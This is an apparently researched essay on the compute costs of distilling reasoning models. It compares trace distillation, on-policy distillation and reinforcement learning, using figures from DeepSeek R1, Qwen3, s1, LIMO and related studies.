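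Neither saving accounts for the RL run that produced the teacher. These experiments measure only c, the compute per student in the break-even formula. If c is a fiftieth of R and the teacher's RL run is the only fixed compute, so that F equals R, then distillation takes less total compute once there are at least two students. A developer who needs only one model saves nothing, because the teacher already is that model.

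Liu and colleagues also found that a dense signal is not enough by itself. When the teacher did not come from the student's own base model, on-policy distillation generally did worse than RL for the same compute. They then selected problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved. RL still did better on held-out problems of this kind, although it has almost no signal on such problems and, by the bit argument, distillation should win easily. Whatever the reason, the compute saved by distillation can't be calculated from bits per attempt alone.

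Thinking Machines Lab explains its result by saying that RL uses most of its compute on search. At every step, the model tries small variations on its current strategy, finds a better one by chance, and makes it more common. The model goes through many intermediate strategies this way, but a student only needs to learn the final one. The lab compares this to science, where a discovery may take years but teaching it afterwards is much easier. It thinks pre-training has no similar shortcut, because what a network learns there is spread over parameters specific to that network.

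It makes sense to count RL's network updates as part of the search, along with writing the attempts, because most updates adjust a strategy that the model will later improve on or abandon. The student's saving can't come only from skipping the writing, since an on-policy student writes attempts too. On Liu and colleagues' figures, updates take 60% of RL's operations and writing takes only 20%, although writing is slow on real hardware and so takes a larger share of the time.

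Another of the lab's experiments fits this reading well. The researchers again distilled the same teacher into the same base, but used only one problem, a calculus question about a limit. The student made 256 attempts at it in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in all, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME, which consists of quite different problems. A student that had to learn solutions one by one could not have done that. RL seems to have added a general way of working that is visible even in one problem. This may have been quite a small change to a base that already had most of the required skills.

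### Do small errors add up over a long trace?

A one-token horizon would be of little use if a student that copied each token almost perfectly still went wrong over 10,000 tokens. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of how programs learn from an expert's demonstrations, have worked on this problem since long before language models existed.

The classic result is a bound by Ross and Bagnell, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate:

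J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Here T is the number of steps, J is the expected total cost over all of them, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the student departs from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. T is squared because the chance of a first slip grows with the number of steps, and after a slip the student may be in a situation the demonstrations never covered and get all the remaining steps wrong too. Keeping the extra cost below 100 tokens in a 10,000-token trace would need an error rate of one in a million. At twice the length, the same limit would need one in four million.

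The bound is a worst case, though some problems do reach it. If reasoning were one of them, developers could rely less on simple copying as traces got longer. In mathematics, a mistake need not ruin the answer, because the student can notice it and go back. R1's traces include doubts and checks, and training on them teaches the student some recovery, at least from the kinds of mistakes R1 makes.

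Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student acts, the expert shows what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the student then trains on the old and new examples together. On-policy distillation uses the same idea, and Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, an error rate of one in 100 is low enough to keep the extra cost over 10,000 tokens to about 100.

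How fast the bound grows with T then depends on u, which stays small when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. In written reasoning, a good teacher often can, by pointing out the double count and correcting it. When a mistake can't be undone, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee also assumes that the student can learn to imitate the expert well in the situations that the student's own steps lead to.

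A newer result suggests that plain copying is safer than the classic bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the same next-token loss that trace distillation uses. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(expert) − J(student) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

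J is a total reward, so higher is better. R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of traces, and |Π| is the number of different behaviours the student's network could represent. The formula doesn't include the length of the traces.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who assume an error rate per step and calculate the resulting loss in performance. Foster and colleagues start from the number of traces. The logarithmic loss adds up over a trace, so minimising it fits the probability of the whole trace. This limits the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in the trace. That chance is the same whether the student or the expert chooses the steps, so the unfamiliar situations after a first mistake add no further factor of trace length.

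The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- The student's network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The total reward has a limit that doesn't grow with length. One mark for a right answer meets this condition, with R equal to 1.
- The student uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| would grow with length.

This formula doesn't cover language models, because they choose their tokens partly at random. For random experts, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker version in which the error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many. If each attempt gets a single mark, the formula still doesn't depend on length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Simplified tests on text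 generation gave mostly the same result, though less clearly.

For reasoning traces, this means that a 20,000-token trace need not be harder to copy than a 10,000-token one, apart from the compute needed to process more tokens. The theorem is informative about how error changes with length, but it is useless for predicting the size of the error or how many traces a developer needs. For a network of 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each, log |Π| is about 355 billion, and with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples the formula allows an error in the millions when the largest possible error is 1.

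The first assumption is the doubtful one for distillation, because the student is often much smaller than its teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when this assumption fails, and they mention distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. Let d² be the squared distance between the teacher's behaviour and that of the best student the network could represent. They constructed cases in which next-token training produces a student whose squared distance from the teacher is of the order of d²T. If d² is 0.0001 and T is 10,000, the product is 1, which is about as far apart as two behaviours can be, even though the network could represent a nearly perfect student.

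Better training can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it with a practical amount of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can lose a factor proportional to T in the worst case. Their result covers the losses used in methods like DAgger, so it probably applies to on-policy distillation too. A method without this factor exists in theory, but it takes far too much computation to use.

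DeepSeek's results are compatible with this theory, since only the student as large as its teacher kept up with it on every test. But small models also start with less knowledge, which could also explain the results, and DeepSeek didn't test whether its students fell further behind on problems that needed longer traces.

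## How large is the cost per student next to the cost of the teacher?

DeepSeek published what it spent on training R1, so we can roughly estimate both the fixed cost F and the cost per student c. The unit is the GPU hour, or one graphics processor running for one hour. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 processors, and *DeepSeek-R1* assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
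|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's training used 512 processors for about 198 hours and produced about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt, including its share of the network updates, took about 69 seconds of processor time and cost about four cents.

The six small students did not depend on all 147,000 GPU hours, because their traces came from a checkpoint that predates R1's final round of RL. That round ran for 1,700 steps, which would take about 17,000 GPU hours at R1-Zero's average of roughly ten per step. The fixed compute behind the students was therefore probably closer to 130,000 GPU hours, which makes little difference to a rough estimate.

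### What the $294,000 leaves out

The total covers the runs that produced R1 but not the work of developing the method. DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 processors but doesn't report the hours used. Its table also has no entry for failed runs, staff, or preparing the tasks, which included generating test cases for code and having people check some of the data.

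Research can cost far more than a single run. The experiments in *$D^2$-OPD* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation, took about 9,000 A100 hours over 50 runs, while a single run took between 130 and 290. The project compared many training methods, so its ratio of at least 30 to one may not apply to DeepSeek. A published figure for c, the cost per student, normally leaves out research too, since it is the price of one successful run. If later developers can reuse the recipe, the cost of the experiments behind it belongs in F.

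Pre-training is the largest omission from R1's total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that rate, pre-training took about 2.3 million GPU hours, or sixteen times R1's total.

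A developer who pre-trained another model of this size and got R1's later training for free would therefore save only about 6% of the combined cost. A developer who spends more on RL relative to pre-training than DeepSeek did would save more.

### What a student of R1 costs

DeepSeek doesn't report the cost of its students, but the same rule gives an estimate. Each student went through the training set of 4.3 billion tokens two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter student, two passes come to

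6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) × 2 ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and three passes to 2.5 × 10²¹. At 40% of the H800's maximum rate, this is between 1,200 and 1,700 GPU hours, or about $2,300 to $3,500.

| Student | Estimated H800 hours | Share of R1's 147,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50–80 | under 0.1% |
| 8B | 290–440 | 0.2–0.3% |
| 32B | 1,200–1,700 | 0.8–1.2% |
| 70B | 2,500–3,800 | 1.7–2.6% |
| All six | 4,800–7,200 | 3–5% |

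This estimate comes from arithmetic, not measurement, and it leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but it should add little at an average of about 5,000 tokens per example. The estimate also leaves out any trial runs DeepSeek made to choose a separate learning rate for each student. If the processors achieved only 20% of their maximum rate, the hours would double, but all six students together would still cost less than a tenth of R1's total.

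The 32B student and R1-Zero use a similar number of parameters per token, 32 billion and 37 billion, so comparing them shows where the difference in processor time comes from. R1-Zero needed 69 seconds of processor time per attempt, while the student needed about 2.6 seconds each time it trained on a trace, on the estimate above. The student also trained on fewer texts, between 1.6 and 2.4 million including repeats, against R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Most of the saving therefore comes from using less processor time per text. R1-Zero had to generate each attempt one token at a time, which uses a processor inefficiently, while a student can process all the tokens of a finished trace at once. R1-Zero's attempts were probably longer too.

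The traces cost $10,000 in total, or a little over one cent per example, including the cost of attempts that DeepSeek threw away.

### Ten to one on Qwen3-8B

R1's total is the cost of training a teacher. The most direct published comparison for R, the cost of giving a student its own RL, is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a teacher's traces, then improved one copy by RL and another by on-policy distillation.

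| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| With RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation took a tenth of the hours that reinforcement learning did and scored 6.8 points higher on AIME. The distilled model presumably passed reinforcement learning's score of 67.6 before its 1,800 hours were up, so the saving in hours would be larger at equal scores.

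However, the comparison has only one RL result, and *DAPO* and *VAPO* showed how much a better RL recipe can change such a result. Thinking Machines Lab and others have since reproduced the distillation half of the experiment on the same base model, but not the RL half, so the tenfold ratio still depends on how good Alibaba's RL was.

The figure for R also depends on the starting model. Both copies, including the one trained with RL, had already learned from a teacher's traces. An 8B model that began RL straight from pre-training would probably have needed more than 17,920 hours to reach the same score, if it could reach it at all.

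### Who pays for the traces

Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with training on more traces. After fine-tuning on 400,000 traces, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024. The lab then estimated the compute needed to reach 70%.

| Way of getting from 60% to 70% | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More traces, up to 2 million | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

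The lab reports two savings, depending on whether the traces already exist. If they do, the first method takes only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and on-policy distillation takes about a ninth as much, 1.7 × 10²⁰, including the teacher's scoring. If the teacher has to write the traces for this one student, the first method takes 4.9 × 10²¹ and the saving is about thirtyfold. The traces can be reused, so the saving falls toward ninefold as a developer trains more students on them. The lab also reports a saving of about 18-fold in GPU hours, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. Leaving the teacher's scoring out of the FLOP count gives roughly the same ratio.

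The lab extrapolated the figure of two million traces from its smaller runs. It calls this an optimistic estimate for trace distillation, since the trend might have stalled before 70%. The lab also equates the compute for RL with the compute for the two million traces, but it derived the RL figure from Alibaba's 17,920 hours under assumptions about the training set-up, so the comparison is not a second measurement of R.

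Both savings apply only to the last ten points. The lab's figures for the larger set match the compute needed for 1.6 million additional traces, so they exclude the 400,000 that both methods start from. Training the student on those 400,000 took 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and generating them with the teacher took 8.5 × 10²⁰. Adding these amounts to both sides reduces the overall saving to about 3.4-fold if the traces already exist and 4.4-fold if they don't. On-policy distillation clearly takes less compute for the last ten points, but most of a student's compute may still go into the ordinary fine-tuning that comes first.

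### Letting the teacher finish early

On-policy distillation normally keeps the teacher running throughout, because the student writes new attempts at every step. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, moved the teacher's work to the beginning:

1. The student trains on traces from the teacher, as in trace distillation.
2. The student then writes one attempt at each problem in a new set.
3. The teacher scores every token of those attempts once, and a program stores the scores.
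4. The student trains on the stored attempts and scores, with the teacher switched off.

The stored attempts become out of date as the student changes, which should bring back some of the weakness of learning from fixed text. But the student changed very little. The average ratio of its new probabilities to its old ones on the stored tokens settled at about 0.94 within 20 steps. The 8B student scored 69.9 on AIME 2024, against 68.5 with the standard method, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

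| GPU hours | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 72 | 120 |
| *Lightning OPD*, total | 20 | 30 |
| – student writes attempts | 10 | 10 |
| – teacher scores them | 2 | 4 |
| – student trains | 8 | 16 |

The fourfold saving at 8B probably has little to do with the teacher's computation. The standard method used 150 steps of 256 attempts, each of at most 4,096 tokens. For a teacher with 32 billion parameters, scoring all those tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven GPU hours at 40% of the maximum rate. Some of the other 113 hours went into the student's own work, but the standard method also requires reserving several GPUs for the teacher, and these may sit idle for much of the run.

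The 30 hours don't include step 1. According to the published settings, the 8B student trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, each filled up to 16,384 tokens. That is 6.3 billion tokens, or about 210 GPU hours by the same rule of thumb. Including this stage, the standard method takes about 330 GPU hours and the new one about 240, just over a quarter less. Neither total includes the time the teacher takes to write the traces.

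It may be hard to avoid having the teacher write the traces. Wu and colleagues found that students did best when the same teacher wrote the traces and scored the attempts. When an 8B student trained on traces from QwQ-32B and was then scored by Qwen3-32B, it reached 65.0 on AIME with the standard method, instead of 68.5. With stored scores, a mismatch lowered results by up to about seven points. A developer with free public traces may therefore have to use the model that wrote them as the teacher, accept a worse student, or pay for new traces. Thinking Machines Lab calculated its ninefold saving on the assumption that traces were already available, and it used traces from QwQ-32B with a Qwen3 model as the teacher.

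More recent methods lower c in other ways. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5B student with several teachers on randomly shortened attempts, which cut the compute per update to 61% of its usual level. A more aggressive setting cut it to 36%, but scores were less consistent across tasks.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used no separate teacher model. One copy of the student was given the reference solution to each problem and scored the attempts of another copy that was given only the question. This used four to eight times fewer tokens than RL. With equal batch sizes, the full eightfold difference comes from attempts of 2,000 tokens instead of 16,000. But the gains were small. Qwen3-8B's average over four mathematics tests rose from 50.0 to 52.2, compared with 51.3 with RL. The reference solutions also included reasoning written by a stronger model, so the method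 did not eliminate the cost of a teacher.

### When distillation costs more than RL

The condition c < R does not always hold. Liu and colleagues found that RL usually beat distillation from an outside teacher at equal compute, and the gap was largest in programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on contest problems and tested it on newer ones. RL reached 46.4% with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B peaked at 28.7% with more than a hundred times as much compute. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as teacher, it peaked at 36.7%, also with far more compute than RL.

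Part of the reason is that the students' answers kept getting longer until they hit the length limit, so each step took more compute. This doesn't happen with every teacher. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a student trained with both RL and a teacher's scores picked up the teacher's more concise style. Its training steps soon took less time than those of ordinary RL, even though the teacher was slightly larger than the reference model it replaced.

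Liu and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with Alibaba's ten-to-one saving. Training the student on traces before on-policy distillation, as Alibaba did, should have helped, but RL still came out ahead when Liu and colleagues tried this with 1.7B and 4B students. Limiting the student to one attempt per problem did let distillation win in mathematics, but not in programming. The size of the student and the quality of each group's RL may also explain the difference. For now, the tenfold saving is best treated as one developer's result with one well-matched pair of models.

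Liu and colleagues' own evidence that distillation costs little comes from teachers that began as copies of the student. These experiments are unusually useful for comparing costs because they measure the teachers' RL and the student's distillation in the same units. Besides finding the 50-fold saving in mathematics, the group trained one specialist per domain by RL and distilled them all into a single student. Distillation cost 5.2% as much as the specialists' RL with two specialists and 8.0% as much with four.

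Here, training two specialists and merging them into one student took 42% less compute than reaching the same accuracy with a single RL run on both domains, so one student was enough to justify training the teachers. Neither specialist could replace the merged model, since neither could handle both domains. The saving seems to come partly from RL working better on one domain at a time, which the formula with a fixed R doesn't capture.

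### How many students repay the teacher?

Putting R1's total together with Alibaba's figures gives F = 147,000, R = 17,920 and c = 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation is then cheaper when

n > 147,000 / (17,920 − 1,800) ≈ 9.1,

which means from the tenth student on. Ten students cost 165,000 hours by distillation and 179,200 by separate RL runs.

This mixes two companies' figures and is only an illustration. R1 did not teach Alibaba's student, and the two companies may have used different processors. The unreported cost of the student's first fine-tuning doesn't affect the threshold, because it would be added to both R and c. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of the others matter:

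| Assumption | Distillation is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| F = 147,000, R = 17,920, c = 1,800 | the 10th student |
| c falls to 120 | the 9th |
| Better RL halves R to 8,960 | the 21st |
| F includes the teacher's pre-training | about the 150th |
| F is only the 5,000 hours for the traces | the 1st |

The 120 hours in the second row are Wu and colleagues' figure for standard on-policy distillation. Dividing the hours for distillation by fifteen lowers the threshold by only one student, because c was already small next to R. The reduction matters more when there are many students. With a thousand, the teacher adds only 147 hours to the average per student, so c makes up nearly all of that average. Better RL methods raise the threshold substantially, although they would presumably also reduce the hours needed to train the next teacher.

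A rough estimate from DeepSeek's figures alone gives an earlier threshold. Its RL run on the 32B model involved more than five million attempts. If each took as much processor time as one of R1-Zero's, the run would have taken about 100,000 hours, and distillation, at about 1,500 hours per student, would use less processor time overall from the second student on. The 32B model fits on far fewer processors and probably wrote shorter attempts, so its run may have taken much less time. At a quarter of the time per attempt, distillation would use less from the seventh student on.

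None of these thresholds applied to DeepSeek's own decision to make small models. DeepSeek had built R1 as a product, and it had already paid for the traces because it used the same set to train R1. The only extra compute was for fine-tuning the six students, which cost between $10,000 and $14,000 in total on the estimate above.

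## How much ability comes from the teacher, and how much was already in the student?

Training a student on R1's traces costs little partly because the student starts from a base model that already knows a lot of mathematics. If that base model could almost reason at length on its own, the traces only have to get it to do so routinely, and a small number should be enough. Most of the cost of the ability would then come from pre-training, which developers repeat for every new base model. If the traces teach skills that the student lacked, the student needs more traces, and the choice of teacher matters more.

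### Results from a thousand traces

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 traces. They collected 59,029 questions, about half of them from one large set of mathematics problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a trace for each. Then they narrowed the pool in three steps:

1. They removed badly formatted examples, which left 51,581, and set aside 384 from sources they trusted.
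2. They removed every question that Qwen2.5-Instruct could solve at either 7B or 32B, which left 24,496.
3. To fill the remaining places, a program repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question from it, with a preference for questions with long traces.

The researchers did not require the answers to be right, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the final traces were correct. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 GPU hours.

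Less than a week later, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples with the same starting model. The team started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7B mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then those that R1 and other strong models solved too often. The solutions came from people, R1 and several smaller models. The team read the solutions with correct answers and picked those that covered the difficult steps at greatest length and included frequent checks of their results.

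| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *s1* | none | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *LIMO* | none | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| *s1* | 1,000 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| *s1* with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| *LIMO* | 817 | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| Bespoke-32B, trained on R1's traces | 17,000 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

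Budget forcing is a technique applied after training. When the model tries to end its reasoning, a program replaces the end marker with the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

*s1* and *LIMO* report scores for the starting model that differ by ten points, or three problems out of 30. Using the *s1* baseline, 1,000 traces produced about half of the AIME gain that DeepSeek got from 800,000. Using the *LIMO* baseline, 817 examples produced about 70% of it. Some of these gains may reflect familiarity with the 2024 exam. The *LIMO* project page (GAIR-NLP, 2025) reports 44.6 on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. That is 12.5 points lower than its 2024 score, compared with a drop of about nine for Light-R1.

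The choice of examples made a large difference. Training on 1,000 random examples from the *s1* pool gave 36.7 on AIME, while training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7, no better than the untrained model. Ye and colleagues trained on solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems, and the best-written solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than the worst. In another test, R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems changed. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5, 16 points more than training on 500 easy ones. Past AIME problems resemble the test, so part of that gain may come from practice on the format, but the same model also did best on MATH500, a broader test.

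Selecting a small training set lowers the cost per student, c, but not the cost of the traces, which is part of F. Muennighoff and colleagues needed a trace for all 59,000 questions before they could choose 1,000, because trace length was one of their criteria. Both teams also used Qwen models to decide which problems were hard enough. A student from another model family might need a different 1,000 problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may suit their own student best.

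### Was the ability already there?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model already learns to reason during pre-training, which covers trillions of tokens and includes a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. Ye and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the LIMO hypothesis. They argue that the number of examples a model needs depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples show it what to do with that knowledge, rather than on how hard the task is. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

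The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which the same training examples could not make up for a student's weaker pre-training. Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pre-training data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model.

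Training the newer model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, lowered its AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5. The collection contains far more mathematics than the 817 examples do, so the 817 must have contributed something other than mathematical content. Most likely, they taught a way of working that involves long attempts, frequent checks and fresh starts. The many wrong answers in the *s1* set support this explanation, since a trace can demonstrate checking and backtracking even if its final answer is wrong.

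Li, Hou and colleagues, whose correction experiment raised a 1.7B student from 28.4% to 74.5%, also looked at the positions where student and teacher ranked different tokens first. At about 63% of these positions, the teacher's first choice was the student's second or third. After a forced correction, the student's uncertainty returned to its normal level within about 40 tokens, so the student could usually continue from the teacher's token. The student therefore seems to have had most of the right tokens among its top choices but ranked them slightly too low. However, the student was a finished Qwen3 model that had already been through Alibaba's own distillation, so the result is weak evidence about a base model straight from pre-training.

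The main objection is that recent base models may have picked up this seemingly latent ability from reasoning text that earlier models wrote. In that case, the thousand traces would only bring out what the models learned from an earlier distillation, which somebody has already paid for.

Two studies found signs that Qwen models had seen test material. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base, given the first 60% of each AIME 2024 question, reproduced the rest word for word in 10 of 30 cases. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 could also complete questions from older mathematics tests, while a Llama model almost never could, and that Qwen3's results collapsed on AIME 2025. These findings are a good reason to distrust scores on old exams, but a model can memorise an exam question without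 having seen a 10,000-token attempt to solve it.

DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B addresses the second possibility. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, so its training data can't include text from o1 or its imitators. RL can evidently develop longer and better reasoning in a model that had no such traces to copy.

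But the RL run was long, so it doesn't show that a thousand traces would have worked on a base model from that period. The Qwen1.5 result suggests they would have done little, but Qwen1.5's training data lacked both mathematics and reasoning traces, and either gap could explain its low score. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Math on the *s1* traces would help separate the two explanations, because its training data included plenty of mathematics but no o1 outputs.

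The cost of training depends on which explanation is right. If ordinary mathematical text is enough to produce the latent ability, each new base model gets it from its own pre-training, and a few traces from any competent teacher can bring it out. If the ability came from older traces mixed into the pre-training data, then distillation happens twice, and the cost of the first round is counted as part of pre-training.

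### More traces still help

Training on a million traces adds quite a lot to what a student gains from a thousand, which would be unexpected if the first thousand only switched on an existing ability. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on AIME rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts after the first 50,000 to 100,000. The lab projected a rise from 60% at 400,000 prompts to 70% at about two million, or a little over four points per doubling.

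Other models have scored higher. The lab notes that DeepSeek later distilled a newer version of R1 into an 8B Qwen3 model, which scored 86%, though DeepSeek did not say how many traces it used. The lab also cites OpenThoughts, a public project to build reasoning datasets, as a case where training on traces alone took a model of about this size past 70%.

In the OpenThoughts project, Guha and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments to test each step of building a dataset separately, and ended with 1.2 million examples. Taking up to sixteen answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the set. Filtering out wrong answers brought no clear benefit, which agrees with the *s1* results. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the target tests.

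*s1* tests the effects of both data quantity and selection. Training on 1,000 random traces gave a score of 36.7 on AIME 2024, while training on the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3, a gain of just under three points per doubling of the data. Training on 1,000 selected traces gave 50.0. Good selection therefore raised the score almost as much as using 59 times the data, but only because a random sample of that size is a poor one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the full pool being 13 points worse than the selected thousand to 20 points better, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from the extra data.

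One result seems to contradict the trend. Ye and colleagues trained the 32B model on an early OpenThoughts set of 114,000 R1 traces, and it scored 50.2 on AIME, lower than when they trained it on their own 817 examples. They attribute this to a poor choice of problems. But Bespoke-32B scored 63.3 with 17,000 traces from the same teacher, so something specific to that dataset or training run probably lowered the score.

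The two findings are compatible if the first traces and the later ones have different effects. A strong base model can already do most individual steps, and a few hundred good examples are enough to make it work at length and check itself. The remaining mistakes have many separate causes, such as a missing geometry technique or a habit of overlooking a case. Any one trace helps with only a few of these, so additional traces should keep helping, but by steadily less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it accounts for the sharp early rise and the slow later one.

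A developer can also choose c, the compute spent on each student. Training the *s1* student took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for training on the full pool and an estimated 1,200 to 1,700 for DeepSeek's 32B student. The *s1* student achieved half of the improvement on AIME with under 1% of the compute used for DeepSeek's student.

### Problems that were out of reach

Average scores can't distinguish a model that has learned to solve new problems from one that has become more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve already. Researchers use pass@k for this. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

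pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5%. With 256 attempts it is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is about 96%. RL then raises A to 80% but lowers B to zero. Pass@1 rises to 40%, which makes the model much more useful in ordinary use, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

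Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in most of the models they examined. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics, and ran similar tests on programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained versions solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In one of the team's own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

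With so many attempts, a model may guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at the AIME problems it rarely solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. They also found that the base model already gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's answers.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 7B student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model it started from, and with an RL-trained version of that base. The student's pass@k curve was clearly above the base's at every k, and the student solved problems that the base did not solve in any number of attempts tested. They conclude that training on a teacher's traces can give a student reasoning patterns it did not have.

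This is the best evidence that the teacher contributes more than a change of habit, but it comes from a single student. That student was trained on 800,000 traces from a teacher with 671 billion parameters, while the RL-trained model learned from its own attempts. Nobody has shown that a thousand traces would similarly widen the range of problems a model can solve. Muennighoff and colleagues compared their student with the starting model's most common answer over 64 attempts, and the starting model still scored lower. But a majority vote misses any correct answer that appears only once or twice, so the comparison doesn't show whether the starting model could produce one.

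If Yue and colleagues are right about RL, it would mostly have made R1 better at using what DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned in pre-training. Much of the small students' new range would then come from the teacher's pre-training, and RL would have put that knowledge into a form that other models can copy. The full cost of that ability would therefore include the large model's pre-training as well as its RL.

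Researchers at NVIDIA dispute the claim about RL. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a 1.5B model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, with extra measures to keep its attempts varied. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model was DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which had already learned from R1's traces. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result. The most likely explanation is that short RL on familiar mathematics mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer RL on tasks the model is bad at can teach it something new.

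### What fails to transfer

Reasoning traces are a poor way to teach facts. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about a company's internal documents. A model of any size can only guess if it has never seen the documents, so the lab had to train its model on them before working on the model's behaviour.

Evidence on other subjects is mixed. Ye and colleagues trained their student only on mathematics problems, none in Chinese, yet it improved from 48.0 to 66.7 on the science questions of GPQA and from 27.3 to 75.4 on a Chinese mathematics competition. The model they trained on 114,000 R1 traces also improved on the competition, but it fell from 48.0 to 42.9 on GPQA and from 56.7 to 39.0 on elementary problems in Chinese. The larger set included science, so its subject matter doesn't explain the loss on GPQA. The same team built one of the datasets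 and tested both, so an independent replication would be valuable.

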